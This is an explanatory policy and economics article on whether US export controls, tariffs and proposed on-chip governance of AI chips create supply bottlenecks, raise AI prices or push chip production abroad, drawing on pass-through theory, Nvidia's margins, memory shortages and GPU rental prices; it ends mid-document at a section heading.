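# Does Regulating AI Hardware Create Bottlenecks, Raise Prices and Move Chip Production Abroad?

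## What does regulating AI hardware mean, and what is the worry?

AI hardware regulation means the rules, in force or proposed, on who may make, buy, import or use AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). The United States has required licences for sales of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, and has charged tariffs on imports of some of these chips since January 2026. Legislators and researchers have also proposed building features into chips that would let someone verify or limit where a chip runs and what it does. Critics warn that such rules will create supply bottlenecks, raise the price of AI, hold back research and push chip production to countries with lighter rules. Supporters reply that hardware is the only input to AI that a government can count and withhold.

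### The AI value chain

AI developers buy or rent processing capacity, which the industry calls compute. Many firms help supply it, and this AI value chain starts with materials and machines. Fabs, the factories that make chips, need pure silicon, special gases and light-sensitive coatings, and the wider industry uses metals such as gallium and germanium, most of which China refines. Fabs also need machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply much of the other equipment.

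Chip design is a separate business, led by Nvidia, with AMD behind. Google and Amazon design processors for their own data centres, and Huawei is the main designer in China. Nvidia and AMD own no fabs, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that runs fabs for other firms. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of which sit beside the processor in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC also runs many of the specialised packaging lines that join the memory to the processor.

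The later stages of the supply chain involve more companies. Several manufacturers, including Foxconn and Dell, assemble servers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the top operators of data centres. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models in data centres, and many companies build products on those models.

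A bottleneck is a step with so few suppliers, or so little spare capacity, that a problem there limits every later step. The chip supply chain had bottlenecks before governments regulated it, with one supplier of the key printing machines, three suppliers of the memory and one dominant foundry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the supply chain "highly inelastic", meaning output responds little when buyers offer more money. Memory was already short in January 2026, when the chair of the House committee on China warned the Commerce Department that a global shortage might keep exporters from meeting the department's licence terms.

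### Kinds of rule

A rule's effect on prices and supply depends on whether it changes the number of chips, who may have them, or the cost of each one.

An export control bars or licenses sales of listed goods to certain countries or buyers. Most export controls on AI chips are destination controls, which restrict who may buy chips but not how many are made. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), in exchange for a payment to the government. The rule that followed in January allows such sales case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the exporter must certify that Chinese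 orders will not delay American ones. This cap does not limit production, because Nvidia may still sell to American customers the chips it may not send to China.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are a mixed case. Like other export controls, they restrict where goods can be sold, but a Chinese fab that cannot buy the machines makes fewer advanced chips, so world production of those chips falls.

An output limit reduces the total number of chips made or sold. The examples for AI chips are proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys schemes for verifying international AI agreements, one of which would monitor electricity use to confirm that countries had shut down their fabs.

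Other rules add a compliance cost, which is what a seller or user spends per chip to meet the rule, without limiting the number of chips or who can buy them. The Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 adds such a cost to permitted sales through a "Know Your Customer" vetting form and new reporting duties for foundries and packaging firms (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). A bill before Congress would add a similar cost by having the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms in chips.

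An import tariff taxes chips when they enter a country. The US tariff took effect in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which permits tariffs on national-security grounds. It charges 25% on a narrow range of advanced chips and exempts those for US data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. Pillsbury points out that, in practice, this leaves only the trade with China. The licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia must bring foreign-made H200s into the country before it can ship them to China, and the tariff is due when they enter. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid.

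That exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to give the President a review of the data-centre chip market by 1 July, but it had not appeared by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

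Environmental and chemical rules apply to chip factories themselves. In 2023, five European governments proposed an EU-wide restriction on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, some of which chip factories use to pattern and etch silicon. Such rules cover only factories in the places that adopt them, so a chipmaker can in principle avoid them by building elsewhere.

### US chip export rules, 2022 to 2026

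The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes most American export controls on chips. Its main steps on AI chips were these:

- **7 October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, bound for China.
- **October 2023:** It widens the controls to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits.
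- **December 2024:** It adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- **15 January 2025:** It publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme.
- **16 January 2025:** It publishes the Due Diligence Rule for foundries and packaging firms.
- **April 2025:** It requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.
- **13 May 2025:** It announces that it is dropping the AI Diffusion Rule.
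- **August 2025:** It approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- **30 September 2025:** It extends controls to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspends the change in November; Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the pause to 10 January 2027.
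- **15 January 2026:** It moves H200-class sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
- **31 May 2026:** It confirms that licence requirements cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported.
- **19 November 2026:** It restricts the renting of compute to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

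Regulation is moving toward tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The reversals matter when measuring the effects of regulation. The H20 went from legal to restricted to legal again within about four months, far less time than it takes to plan and build a fab.

### Why governments want the rules

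The reasons that BIS gives are mainly military. It announced the 2022 controls as a way to restrict China's ability to produce advanced military systems, weapons of mass destruction among them, and to make faster and more accurate military decisions, according to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). Four years later the agency is more specific about AI. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, it argues that access to large amounts of compute lets a country train and run models that could help develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and produce disinformation. On that reasoning it makes little difference whether a company owns the chips or rents them. The accompanying press release, Bureau of Industry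 and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), accordingly presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI, by executive order.)

The controls have an economic aim as well as a military one. The Congressional Research Service says they are meant to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. According to GAO, the government's auditor, BIS regards the restrictions and the incentives for domestic chipmaking as parts of a single policy. The US government therefore sees economic harm to Chinese industry as a sign that the policy is working, and the dispute is over the harm to everyone else.

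Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI have another reason to regulate chips, separate from rivalry with China. Sastry and colleagues observe that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects that a regulator can detect, count and keep from a buyer. Their paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities, though not all of them endorse every claim. They discuss an international registry of AI chips, mandatory reports of large training runs, and arrangements under which several parties must consent before a risky run goes ahead. Much of the case rests on a regulator being able to reach most of the world's AI chips through a handful of firms. Because supply is so concentrated, a badly drawn rule could also do damage quickly.

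### The warning and who has made it

Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute, but they list "economic impacts" among the significant risks of "naïve or poorly scoped approaches". Their summary of the risks covers privacy, leaks of commercial information, concentrated power and the incentive for countries to decouple from the controlled supply chain, but not shortages or higher chip prices. One of their remedies is to exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI chips from the rules.

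Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has opposed proposals to license high-end computing. He argues that requiring permission would slow innovation and competition.

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra is mostly concerned with power. She argues that controls built into chips would let governments and chip companies decide what others may compute, which would hurt new competitors and therefore innovation. She also expects the controls to be self-defeating, because the more valuable AI is, the more reason China and others have to build their own chip industries. She does not think separate industries are bad in themselves, and she makes no forecast about prices.

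The broadest version of the worry came from Nvidia, which sells AI chips. In January 2025 it published a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, that the AI Diffusion Rule "threatens to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide". Nvidia had a commercial interest, since the rule would have limited how many chips it could sell in most countries. The statement includes no estimate of lost output, higher prices or cancelled research.

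*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, estimates that extending tariffs to data-centre chips and servers would cost about $180 billion a year. At a 25% rate, collecting that much in tariffs would require $720 billion of taxable imports a year. The processing units in Hsiao's count were imported at an annual rate of roughly $286 billion, so the estimate must assume a wider class of goods, a higher tariff rate, fast growth in imports or costs beyond the duty itself. The estimate also concerns a tariff that the government has so far only proposed, and it does not cover export controls.

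Put together, these statements contain four claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

A rule creates a bottleneck directly if it removes capacity from a step with few suppliers, as an output limit or a ban on an essential chemical might. A licence requirement for sales to China does not reduce TSMC's capacity. A rule can also create a bottleneck less directly, by provoking retaliation. China has answered American controls with its own controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets. In July 2025, BIS lifted a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

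Under ordinary economics, bottlenecks raise prices when a rule shrinks the total supply of chips. How much prices rise depends on pass-through, the share of a cost increase that sellers add to their price, and on elasticity, the percentage by which demand or supply changes when the price changes by one percent. If a rule only shuts out some buyers, the chips they would have bought are available to everyone else, and prices elsewhere may even fall. The January 2026 rule appears to rest on this logic, because its protection of American orders from Chinese ones would otherwise be unnecessary.

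The third claim, that higher prices cut investment and research, is often confused with the claim that lost sales do. A university that can afford fewer chips does less research because of the price. A chipmaker that loses its Chinese customers may also do less research, but because it has less revenue, which can happen without any price increase. It is hard to argue both claims strongly at the same time. While AI chips are sold out, a forbidden sale to China costs Nvidia little because another buyer will take the chips. Once they are not sold out, the forbidden sale does reduce Nvidia's revenue, but scarcity no longer explains a high price.

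The last worry is that production will move. Chipmakers might build fabs in countries with lighter rules, cloud companies might put data centres abroad, or a country under controls might build a rival industry, as Vipra expects. American export controls give a chipmaker little reason to relocate a fab, because the foreign direct product rule extends them to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. A company that moved a production line from Arizona to Malaysia and kept its American tools would still need the same licence to sell to China.

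## How would a rule on chips reach the price of AI?

In the simplest case, a rule adds a cost to each chip. That cost works much like a tax, and economists have a well-tested theory of who ends up paying a tax.

### An added cost when many sellers compete

Suppose a rule adds $100 to the cost of every chip, through paperwork or a security feature. Sellers would like to raise the price by $100. At that price some buyers want fewer chips, so sellers with unsold stock cut the price again, and some of them also make less. The price settles where buyers want as many chips as sellers are willing to make. How much of the $100 is left in it depends on which side can more easily walk away. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin worked this out in 1871–72, and Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, derive his result as a formula:

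pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Demand elasticity is normally negative, because people buy less when prices rise, but the formula ignores the minus sign. Suppose a rule adds $100 to the cost of a chip. If the supply elasticity is 4 and the demand elasticity is −1, pass-through is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), so buyers pay $80 more and sellers absorb $20. If the supply elasticity is only 0.1, pass-through is 0.1 ÷ 1.1 and buyers pay about $9 more.

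This result doesn't depend on who hands over the money. A $100 charge on the data centre has the same effect on both of them as a $100 charge on the chipmaker, because the price before the charge adjusts.

In the short run, AI chips are close to the case with very low supply elasticity. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Nvidia said that its customers' forecasts implied sales would double in the next financial year, but that it could supply only enough for about 70% growth. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year, in January 2028.

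When output cannot rise, the price rises until buyers want no more chips than there are. That price can be far above the cost of making a chip, and the extra profit is called scarcity rent. A $100 compliance cost changes neither the number of chips nor what buyers will pay for them, so the seller pays it out of the scarcity rent and the price hardly moves. If the cost exceeded the rent, some production would become unprofitable and supply would fall.

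### Market power and Nvidia's margins

The formula assumes many competing sellers, but Nvidia dominates its market. Weyl and Fabinger extend the theory to a monopolist, for whom pass-through also depends on the shape of the demand curve. Two simple cases show how much that shape matters. In both, the monopolist has spare capacity and each extra chip costs the same to make.

If demand is a straight line, a monopolist passes on half of any added cost. If the demand elasticity is −2 at every price, the monopolist earns most by charging twice its cost, so a $100 increase in cost raises the price by $200. Markets with a few sellers fall between monopoly and competition. With straight-line demand, two identical firms that each choose how much to make pass on two-thirds of any added cost.

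Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through tends to be high for niche products that some buyers value far more than others, and lower for products that save everyone about the same amount of money. AI chips have some of both qualities, so the theory does not predict a specific pass-through rate for them. Pass-through is easier to predict for a monopolist with no spare capacity. It already charges the price that sells its whole output, and a small added cost gives it no reason to change that price.

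A rule can be expensive even when pass-through is low. A small cost reduces a monopolist's profit by about the full amount, and buyers also pay a higher price. In the straight-line case, a cost of $100 per chip takes about $100 per chip from the seller and $50 from the buyer. The combined loss is more than $100 because the monopolist was already selling too few chips and now sells even fewer.

Nvidia could absorb a sizeable cost. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. If a rule added a cost equal to 2% of the price of those products and Nvidia absorbed all of it, the margin would fall to about 73%.

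The rise in memory prices during 2026 gives some indication of whether Nvidia would choose to absorb the added cost. Nvidia told investors in August that memory costs would push its gross margin down to 71–72% by the quarter ending in January 2027. It was also raising prices. *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (Morganbesser, 2026) reports the increase for servers containing its AI chips, and Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) adds that it applies to systems shipped from early 2027. With the higher prices in force, Nvidia expects a margin of 72–73%.

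Those figures imply that Nvidia will pass on much of its extra cost. If the price of a system that cost $25 to make rises from $100 to $115 and the margin settles at 72.5%, the system now costs about $32 to make, so the price has risen by $15 and the cost by about $7. Not every product's price will rise by 15%, and the mix of products is changing. But at a 72.5% margin, an average price increase of about 3.5% would recover all of the extra cost.

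This seems to count against the theory that a seller at full capacity should pass on almost none of a cost increase. One explanation is that demand was growing at the same time and would have raised prices anyway. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, attributed the memory shortage to the same surge in demand that drives the company's growth. Another explanation is that Nvidia had been charging less than it could. Customers wanted more chips at its prices than it could deliver, so it could raise prices without losing sales, and a new regulatory cost might prompt it to do so.

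A higher price for chips would not necessarily raise the price of AI. If Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay, the cloud companies that get the chips keep the difference. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the same call that renting out GPU time was "insanely profitable". While compute is sold out, the rental price depends on what users will pay for the available supply, so a more expensive chip first reduces the cloud company's profit.

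### How much of the price of AI is chips?

In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, models the cost of a typical data centre that supplies its computing equipment with one gigawatt of power. In the model, the centre needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, or about $8.5 billion a year when the total is spread over the life of the equipment. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Epoch AI stresses that the model does not describe an actual site and that it assumes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system.

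Other estimates are higher in dollars but similar in proportion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Nvidia estimates about $60 billion for its newest generation, Vera Rubin, and expects to receive $40 billion of that. The $40 billion also covers networking equipment and general-purpose processors, and servers contain parts other than AI chips, so the AI chips' share is lower than any of these figures.

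AI companies also pay for staff, data and marketing. Nvidia says roughly 70% of venture capital invested in AI goes on compute. If servers are 60% of the cost of compute, they account for about 42% of what those companies spend. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a service, since venture-funded companies are not typical of the industry and spend much of their money on growth. Still, it suggests that one-half is a fairly high estimate of chips' share of the cost.

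Most of the cost of making an AI chip is now memory. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory accounts for 63% of component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, while the processor silicon made at TSMC accounts for only 13–14%. A 10% rise in the price of memory would therefore add about 6% to component costs. Since Nvidia's direct costs are only a quarter of its prices, passing the increase on dollar for dollar would add at most 1.6% to the price of a chip.

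### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that chips make up half the cost of an AI service, sellers compete at every stage, and the elasticity of demand for chips is the same at every price.

If a rule adds a cost equal to 2% of a chip's price, the chip price rises by between 0% and 2%, depending on how much of the cost is passed on, and the price of the AI service rises by between 0% and 1%. The increase in the service price stays near the bottom of that range if chips are sold out. If the rule instead adds 2% to Nvidia's production cost, the effects are only a quarter as large.

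Now suppose that an output limit cuts the number of chips by 20%. The price has to rise until buyers want only 80 chips for every 100 they bought before:

new price ÷ old price = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(1 ÷ demand elasticity)

With an elasticity of −0.5, the price is multiplied by 0.8 to the power of −2, or 1.56, a rise of 56%. With an elasticity of −2, the price rises by 12%.

Suppose a destination control shuts out buyers who used to take 15 of every 100 chips, while output stays the same. At the old price, the remaining buyers want only 85. If their price elasticity of demand is −1, the price must fall by 15% for them to buy all 100.

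| Rule | Demand elasticity | Change in chip price | Change in service price, if passed on in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost of 2% | any | 0% to +2% | 0% to +1% |
| Output limit of 20% | −0.5 | +56% | +28% |
| Output limit of 20% | −2 | +12% | +6% |
| Destination control on 15% of sales | −1 | −15% | −7.5% |

The effect of an output limit depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand, which nobody has measured well for AI chips. The elasticity also determines whether chipmakers gain. If it is −0.5, a limit that cuts chip sales by a fifth raises chipmakers' revenue by 25%, at the expense of everyone who uses AI, so the limit could be profitable for them. If it is −2, the same cut lowers their revenue by 11%.

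All these changes are relative to what the price would have been without the rule. Prices outside China could rise in a year when the United States tightened its controls because demand elsewhere grew faster than supply. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia earned less than 1% of its data-centre revenue from H200 shipments to customers in China, and it still could not meet demand from other countries. The theory implies that the shortage elsewhere would have been worse if Chinese companies had been free to bid for the same chips.

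### When lost sales reduce investment

The 15% fall in price lasts only as long as output is fixed. Lower prices make new fabs and packaging lines less profitable, so companies build fewer of them, and over several years the supply of chips becomes smaller than it would otherwise have been. The price ends up 8% below its original level if the long-run supply elasticity is 1, and 4% below if it is 3. If the industry can expand or shrink without changing its cost per chip, capacity ends up 15% smaller and the price returns to its original level.

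The price would end up higher than before only if making fewer chips raised the cost of each one. This is possible because designing a chip costs the same however many are sold. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion in the quarter to October, or 8% of revenue. If Nvidia spent the same amount but sold 15% fewer chips, these expenses would rise by about 18% per chip, an increase equal to 1.4% of the chip's price. Fabs and memory plants have much larger fixed costs, so their costs per chip could rise more.

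If lost revenue also led chipmakers to do less research, chips would improve more slowly and the cost of compute would fall more slowly. This is the most serious way a destination control could make AI more expensive outside the restricted country.

Lost Chinese sales do not currently seem to be holding back orders for new supply. In its November 2026 forecast, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre compute in China, but its supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The lost sales would be more likely to hold back orders if demand elsewhere weakened, because Chinese orders could then have kept factories busy.

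### When a small input does large damage

So far the size of an effect has depended on how much chips cost. Charles Hulten's *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978) shows a general result of this kind for whole economies. In an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales. If sales equal 1% of national income and productivity falls by 10%, national income falls by about 0.1%. This is true whether the product is essential or trivial, because the industry's sales already reflect how much buyers value a little more or a little less of it.

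Hulten's rule can understate the effect of trouble in the early stages of the chip supply chain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that foundries, memory makers and makers of chipmaking equipment each receive only 3–4% of what a data centre costs to build. By Hulten's rule, losing a tenth of the memory would therefore reduce output by 0.3% to 0.4%. But an AI chip cannot work without its memory, and nothing can replace it. If a tenth of the memory disappears and all the rest was already in use, about a tenth of the chips cannot be made, which is at least 25 times the loss that Hulten's rule gives.

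The rule fails here because it applies only to small changes. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi studied larger ones in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). When buyers cannot easily replace an input, a shortage raises its price by a greater percentage than the quantity falls. Buyers then spend more on it, so its share of the economy grows and each further loss does more damage than the one before. When an input is easy to replace, its share shrinks and each further loss does less damage. Baqaee and Farhi found that accounting for this almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

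The same calculation shows why a shortage of memory raises chip prices much more than a tax on memory does. A 10% rise in the price of memory adds at most 1.6% to the price of a chip if Nvidia passes on only its extra cost. A 10% cut in the quantity of memory means 10% fewer chips, which raises the price of a chip by 23% if the elasticity of demand is −0.5. Hulten's theorem also assumes that prices are close to costs, but Nvidia charges four times what its products cost to make.

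A shortage like this could start with processor silicon, memory or packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that any one of these can limit the growth of compute. A shortage could also come from retaliation. China has controls on gallium and rare earths, which cost little compared with the products that need them. If China responds to a destination control by withholding such a material, the control can reduce the world's supply of chips and raise prices that would otherwise have fallen. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, includes this risk in a model of export controls. In the model, if tighter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best US policy is to restrict exports without banning them completely.

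Supply can also fail even when no single step runs short. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) studies long chains of firms in which each firm needs several specialised inputs and each supplier relationship has some chance of breaking down. A firm can produce only if it has at least one working supplier for every input, and those suppliers need working suppliers of their own.

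In a very long supply chain where every product needs two inputs and each input has two possible suppliers, the model's equation implies that about 97% of firms can produce if each relationship works 90% of the time. If each works 85% of the time, about 86% can. Just below 84.4%, production collapses completely, because failures at one stage cause more failures at the next than the spare suppliers can make up for. Companies may operate close to that point because reliable relationships cost money and part of the benefit goes to other firms further along the chain, so firms invest too little in them.

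A rule could therefore do more harm than its compliance cost suggests if slow licences or frequent changes to the list of restricted firms make every cross-border relationship slightly less dependable. The model fits the AI chip industry only loosely, because the real supply chain is finite and large companies such as Nvidia and TSMC watch their suppliers closely and pay to secure supply years ahead. The industry's more obvious weakness is that several steps have only one supplier, so a single failure at one of them can disrupt the whole chain.

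### How buyers and developers adjust

Several adjustments weaken the link between chips and the price of AI. Developers can, for example, get more out of each chip. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that scarce compute encourages this, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With limited access to the best chips, DeepSeek used models that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and it compressed the data that a model holds in memory while working. The paper says that DeepSeek's models matched the leading ones for a fraction of the cost.

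They say only that export controls were "arguably" the cause. Developers with plenty of chips also want to cut costs, and Bornstein and Bedi report that Google reduced its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. DeepSeek might have made many of the same improvements anyway. Greater efficiency also may not relieve a chip shortage. If a more efficient model halves the price of a service and people then use it three times as much, developers need more chips than before. Bornstein and Bedi note that total emissions from AI have kept rising even as emissions per prompt have fallen.

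Chips are improving much too fast for a small compliance cost to cancel the gains. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin cuts the cost of producing a given amount of text 35-fold compared with its predecessor, Grace Blackwell Ultra. That is a seller's figure and will not hold for every use. But even if the true improvement were only twofold, a 1% effect from compliance would be hard to detect in the price of AI, which would fall slightly less than it otherwise would have.

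Buyers can also switch to other chips. Google and Amazon have their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic are designing theirs, according to an analyst on Nvidia's August call. Huang replied that many such chips suit only one service or one cloud, whereas Nvidia's can do every kind of AI work anywhere. These alternatives protect buyers against a rule that applies only to Nvidia's products, but much less against a rule on memory or foundries, because most of the rival chips need the same memory and come from the same foundry.

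Finally, owners can adjust to higher prices for new chips by keeping their old ones for longer. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven. However, old chips do less work for the same electricity, which matters most to companies that cannot get more power.

Old chips also delay the effect of an output limit, because the price of AI depends on all the compute in use. Suppose chips made this year would have supplied 40% of that compute. A 20% cut in production then removes only 8% of it, and with an elasticity of −0.5 the price of compute rises by 18%, compared with 56% if all compute had fallen by 20%. If the limit stays in place, the shortfall grows each year as the older chips wear out.

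## Have chip shortages and rules raised AI prices so far?

Memory became several times more expensive during 2026, and rents for Nvidia's newest AI chips rose steeply. There is little evidence that the price AI users pay for a given quality of output rose comparably. Demand and limited memory capacity caused most of the rise in hardware prices. Regulation has had its clearest effect in China, where buyers have paid large premiums for banned chips.

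### Memory

Computers and phones hold the data they are working on in DRAM, and high-bandwidth memory is stacked DRAM. Large customers buy DRAM at contract prices, which they usually renegotiate every quarter. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, put the rise in these prices at up to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Consumer Reports. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reports later TrendForce figures of about 80% for the second quarter, 40% for the third and an estimated 20% for the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower TrendForce forecast of 10–15% for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter, and 15–20% for the flash memory in storage drives.

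Together, these increases would bring DRAM to nearly three times its first-quarter price by the end of the year. The price would be between five and six times that of late 2025 if the first quarter's rise is included at its maximum. This figure is rough because the quarterly estimates may cover different mixes of products. The research firm Gartner projected a much smaller rise for 2026, of about 130% for DRAM and solid-state drives.

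Memory makers can earn more from AI servers than from phones and laptops, so they have moved production toward servers. The switch uses a lot of capacity. Micron told investors in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory took about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. Even after shifting production, the three big makers were meeting only about half of the demand for high-bandwidth memory, according to Consumer Reports.

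蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, summarises TrendForce's account of what limits memory supply. Memory makers had agreed to produce more of the server memory that customers wanted but lacked components, packaging and testing capacity, and the flexibility to change what their fabs produced. Long-term contracts that keep prices within a set range partly protected some server customers. Phone makers' memory allocations were tight even though they were building fewer phones.

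EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that DRAM prices will keep rising in 2027, with smaller rises in each quarter that compound to between 8% and 31% over the year. The same forecast puts HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, so the 288 gigabytes in one of Nvidia's Rubin processors would cost roughly $6,900 to $12,700.

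*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said DRAM supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. If the whole market lost that much supply, prices would probably rise far faster than TrendForce expects, so the figure may apply only to the customers that memory makers serve last.

Cloud companies are already spending much more on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rises 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. Those figures imply that spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9% in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's plan to have enough supply for sales to grow about 70%, so the 68% looks too high. But even a much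 smaller share would make memory a major cost of building data centres.

### AI chips and rented compute

Prices for AI chips are harder to follow because large customers negotiate privately. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, found Nvidia's H100 on sale for $25,000–35,000 in July 2026 (*NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026*, 2026). That is close to its 2023 price, although Nvidia has since released two newer generations. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, rose by more than 50% to $13,250, according to Wccftech (2026). Nvidia's own price increase for AI servers has not yet taken effect.

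Trade data seem to show a larger increase. CCIA points out that the United States imported 9% fewer processing units from Mexico in 2025 than in 2019, while the average value of each rose three and a half times, and concludes that servers have become more expensive. But a unit in 2025 could contain many more chips than one in 2019, so the increase may reflect bigger machines as well as higher prices.

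Rents are a better guide to what compute costs at a given moment. In *$2 H100s* (2024), Eugene Cheah reported that the rent for an H100 fell from a 2023 peak of about $8 an hour to around $2 in 2024. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the rent in mid-October 2026 at $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, and the median advertised rate at $3.53. Renting this older chip therefore costs more than it did two years ago, but much less than in 2023.

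Tunguz, an investor, reports that the hourly price of renting the newer B200 more than doubled in the spring, from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. His figures for the gap between the B200 and the older H200 imply that the H200 rose 55%, from $2.03 to $3.15. By 28 November the B200 had reached $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That figure is an "implied" price and may not be comparable with the spring ones, so it is not safe to conclude that rents quadrupled.

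### What users pay per token

AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens. On 7 November 2026, the provider CloudGPU charged $0.135, less than 1/200 of that price, for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that is better than the original GPT-4 at most tasks. *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists another provider at $0.01.

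A more systematic analysis by Epoch AI in 2025 found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50 times. The main reasons were smaller models that did the same work, better software and better chips. With improvements this large, AI prices can fall even when chip rents rise sharply. If the rent for a chip doubles but the chip produces three times as many tokens, the cost of each token still falls by a third.

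The shortage may still have affected users. Prices might have fallen faster without it, and a list of prices on one day cannot show whether the decline slowed during 2026. Silicon Data, which tracks the compute market, publishes a daily *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* that blends prices from many developers, but the index can also rise because customers choose better, more expensive models. Customers who always buy the newest model may also spend more per task, since many recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

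### The 44% rise in graphics card prices

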